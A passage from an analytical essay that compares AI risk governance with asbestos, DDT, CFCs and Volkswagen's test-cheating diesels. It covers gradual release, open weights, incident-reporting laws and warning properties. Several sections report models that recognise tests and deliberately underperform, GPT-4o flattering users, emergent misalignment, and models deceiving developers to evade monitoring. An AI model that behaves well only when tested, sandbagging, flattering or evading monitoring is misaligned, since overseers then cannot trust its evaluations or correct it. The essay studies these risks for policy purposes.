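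Outside researchers also depend on AI companies for information, as they did on asbestos companies. AI companies usually disclose little about their training data, and they keep some of their most capable models to themselves. A university can't train its own equivalent of a leading model to test, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Selikoff avoided relying on the asbestos companies by using a union's membership records. No outsider has an equally complete record of what people ask chatbots and what happens to those people afterwards.

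A third similarity is that there are few suppliers. Services in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, so one fault can affect all three sectors at once. Bengio and colleagues add that models from different companies may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing, as when Grünenthal tested for drowsiness and a lethal dose. The 2026 review describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

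### New technologies as experiments on society

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is then an experiment on society, even if no one calls it that. Asbestos and DDT are common examples because their harms emerged only after long use.

Doctors who experiment on patients need the patients' informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this rule can't simply be extended to technology, since the information people would need may not exist and each person affected would have a veto. He instead derives sixteen conditions from the principles of medical ethics. For example, developers should first learn what they can by other reasonable means. They should then introduce the technology gradually, watch for harm and be able to stop. A democratically legitimate body should approve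 the experiment, and the people in it should have a say in how it is set up. He treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override.

ChatGPT's release in 2022 met few of these conditions, because OpenAI opened it to the public at once and no elected body approved it. Some later releases have been more gradual. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first, so that its capabilities could be assessed. OpenAI opened it to everyone on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyberattack capabilities. These restrictions are a step towards gradual introduction, but capability assessments test mainly for dangers that people have already identified.

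The release of a technology is also usually a poor "experiment", since it has no planned comparison group. The Chicago trial of DES was informative because about half the women took a placebo. Once nearly everyone uses a technology, few people are left to compare them with. Gradual release therefore has the further advantage of leaving some people unexposed for a while.

White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that some ignorance about AI will remain however much research people do. They give three reasons:

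- Nobody can learn everything about how a model will behave before people use it, partly because of time and cost and partly because a trained network is so hard to interpret.
- New knowledge reveals new gaps in knowledge.
- Some effects are of a kind that nobody can anticipate.

One example is a student's program that learned to distinguish photographs of animals from other photographs. It passed its test by relying on the blurred backgrounds that photographers use to make an animal stand out, rather than by recognizing animals.

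The first reason is now a little weaker, because researchers can find some meaningful components inside a model, as OpenAI did with its "toxic persona". Bengio and colleagues still judge such methods unreliable. The second reason fits emergent misalignment well, since its discovery started an argument about which models it affects and why. White and Lidskog conclude that places that use AI need measures to contain harm from unexpected behaviour. For instance, a hospital that can check or override a program's advice has some protection whatever the reason for the error.

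### The gravest harms already have names

CFCs had been in production for 44 years before anyone suggested in print that they might destroy ozone. Warnings about AI, by contrast, came more than half a century before modern language models. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might give a machine the wrong purpose and be too slow to stop it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed under their control.

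The possibility that AI escapes human control is a matter of uncertainty rather than ignorance, because people know what outcome they are arguing about but have no agreed basis for estimating its probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and that experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

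Ignorance still matters for AI, and the history of asbestos gives one reason for caution. Inspectors who concentrated on asbestosis set a dust limit that left people at risk of another fatal disease. AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage serious risks, mostly concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. Tests for those dangers would not have revealed that the 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users.

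The other reason is that historians decide in hindsight which harm mattered most. In 1898 Lucy Deane could reasonably have thought that she had identified the main danger of asbestos. AI is at a similarly early stage, so nobody can yet say whether the harm that will matter most has already been identified.

### How soon harm appears, and who can stop it

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or remove it for every user at once. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days and began withdrawing the update. DDT and CFCs, by contrast, stayed in the environment after governments banned them.

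This speed depends on the effect being visible in a single conversation. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI may weaken critical thinking. Early use may also shape the skills children develop. Such effects could take years to show, which would make the "latency lacuna" that misled people about asbestos even harder to avoid. A child who starts using chatbots at eight will have used many models by eighteen. If a study then finds harm, developers can answer that they replaced those models long ago, much as people blamed each new asbestos case on the dusty conditions of the past.

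Some models are also impossible to withdraw. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run it. Websites that host the files can delete them, which stops casual users, but existing copies remain. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. By early 2026, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, withdrawing it may therefore gain only a year or so before an open model has the same ability.

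### A product that changes, and may respond to testing

A molecule of CFC-12 made in 1930 was identical to one made in 1974, so forty years of research concerned the same substance. Each new AI model is partly a new object. Emergent misalignment, for example, appears in some models and not in others. If every new model had an independent 2% chance of a serious hidden fault, the chance that at least one of thirty models had such a fault would be 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). The chances are not really independent, because developers use similar methods and data. As with PFAS and their close substitutes, this similarity makes it easier to apply findings about one model to the next, but it also makes a fault more likely to recur.

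Unlike a chemical, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

Say there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test detects the tendency 80% of the time. If the model passes, the estimate should fall to 2.2%. But if half of dangerous models can distinguish the test from normal use and behave well during it, passing lowers the estimate only to 6.3%. Repeating the test can never bring it below 5.3%, because repetition catches only the other half. By contrast, testing a chemical on more rats or for longer would normally improve the estimate.

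Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison to AI than any chemical. The company programmed them to reduce their emissions during official tests, and in 2014 American researchers measured higher emissions on the open road. Someone similarly has to observe AI models in ordinary use, but unlike the cars, a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

AI researchers have some advantages over toxicologists. They can copy a model exactly, run it millions of times and examine its internal activity, none of which is possible with a patient. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment without exposing the public to it. Ignorance about AI may therefore be easier to reduce than ignorance about chemicals, if researchers think of the right experiment and have access to the model.

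### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but that people and institutions will decide how. They expect the transformation to take decades, because firms have to reorganise their work around a new technology before they gain much from it. Factories took about forty years to do this with electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

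They think that most harm will come from how people use AI, so slow adoption gives governments time to respond. They also doubt that anyone can reliably identify the risks in advance. They recommend resilience, which means preparing beforehand to limit the damage when harm occurs. Their proposals include early-warning systems, reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks.

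Resilience is a good response to ignorance because many of the measures don't depend on a list of possible harms. A power company that can run its grid by hand is safer whether its software fails because of a bug, an attack or something nobody has imagined. But there is little evidence that resilience works for AI. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

Slow adoption is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. CFCs also spread over decades, and governments did not use the time to act. Slow adoption helps only if the harm becomes visible before most people depend on the product. The 2024 figures are also old. The 2026 review found that people had taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, though Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that early computer users spent more time on their machines.

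Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system would have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. This argument works well against the fear of a machine that takes every order too literally, because its owners would soon notice. It is weaker against a model that recognises when it is being tested. By 2026, OpenAI's agents had also reached financial, medical and government data, so companies do not always wait for a long record of good behaviour.

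The hardest disagreement is over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a fault in a dominant model would affect everyone who relied on it. They cautiously favour open releases, while accepting that these could make it harder to control an AI far more capable than people. "Late lessons" recommends variety, which supports open release, and caution about anything irreversible, which counts against it. Variety will limit the damage if the unforeseen problem is a fault in one popular model, but the power to withdraw the model will matter more if the problem is a dangerous ability that any user can exploit.

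### Which lessons carry over

Governments have adopted the lesson of recording incidents more readily than any other. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these largely by their results, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An accompanying voluntary code sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days.

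California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models fifteen days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It covers a narrower list of incidents, including injuries after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. New York has passed a law with a 72-hour limit, due to take effect in January 2027.

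A definition based on results covers unforeseen harms better, because the cause can be anything. If someone died after a chatbot had encouraged their delusions, the death could count as an incident in Europe, provided somebody made the connection, but it would hardly fit California's list. The flattery in GPT-4o would probably have fallen outside both definitions. Another model is the American register of vaccine side effects, which accepts reports of any illness after a vaccination, without proof that the vaccine caused it. An AI register run this way could collect effects that no legislator had thought to list. It would also collect many coincidences, so researchers would have to test the patterns in it as they test reported cancer clusters.

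Companies already monitor released models for misuse and can quickly detect sudden changes in a model's behaviour. Monitoring must also cover slow effects on users, which requires studies that follow the same people for years and record which models they used. Without such studies, nobody will be able to connect an effect with its cause, but neither the European nor the Californian law provides for them.

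Progress on independent data is mixed. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework in August 2026 for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models, but did not release it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't check which dangers the government tests for or suggest what it has missed.

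The law does little about irreversibility. The EU exempts makers of freely licensed open models from some documentation duties unless the model is among the most powerful. Experience with PCBs and CFCs would suggest requiring more of makers whose products cannot be recalled, though openness also lets independent researchers examine the models. Developers can make open models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data, but only if they already know it is dangerous. In one study, this method resisted later tampering ten times better than safeguards added after training.

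Variety is hard to achieve because having many suppliers isn't enough. Like the ten chemically similar refrigerants, ten chatbots from different companies may all have the same fault if they were trained on similar data or on one another's output.

### What could serve as a warning property

No property of an AI model corresponds exactly to persistence in a chemical. Cremer and Whittlestone propose a different kind of warning for AI, which they call canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. Experts choose an event, such as AI undermining democracy, and list the technical milestones that would lead to it. They then map how the milestones depend on each other and monitor those that would make many others possible. This could give the public time to debate a foreseeable danger. But because the method starts from an event someone has named, it reduces uncertainty about when that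 event will happen and can't reveal effects nobody has thought of.

Several properties of a model or its release could play the part of persistence more directly:

| Property | Why it might matter | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable | Developers can also improve a model after training |
| Published weights | Nobody can end a harm by withdrawing the model | Openness also helps outsiders find faults |
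| Number of people and services that depend on it | A fault would reach all of them | The number may be small at release and grow later |
| Ability to act without a person's approval | Damage can occur before anyone steps in | Users may grant more access later |
| Ability to recognise tests | Good results become less reliable | A model may have it without showing it |

Regulators already set thresholds based on computing power. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is the poorest match for persistence because it doesn't indicate how far an unforeseen harm would spread or how long it would last.

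Published weights and the number of users come closer. Together they allow a rough sum like the one for chemicals in the environment:

exposure = people using the model × time until they stop

A full week of ChatGPT with the flattering update would have meant about 500 million user-weeks of exposure. An open model with the same fault and one million users would reach 520 million user-weeks if they kept using it for ten years. A regulator who looked only at the number of users would overlook the second model.

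A regulator using these properties would have flagged GPT-4o for its reach and OpenAI's agents for their freedom to act, but could not have predicted flattery or any other particular effect from them. Nearly every leading model would also be flagged, so the properties are of little use for deciding what to ban. They could still help a regulator decide which models to release in stages, and how long to watch each group of users before admitting the next.
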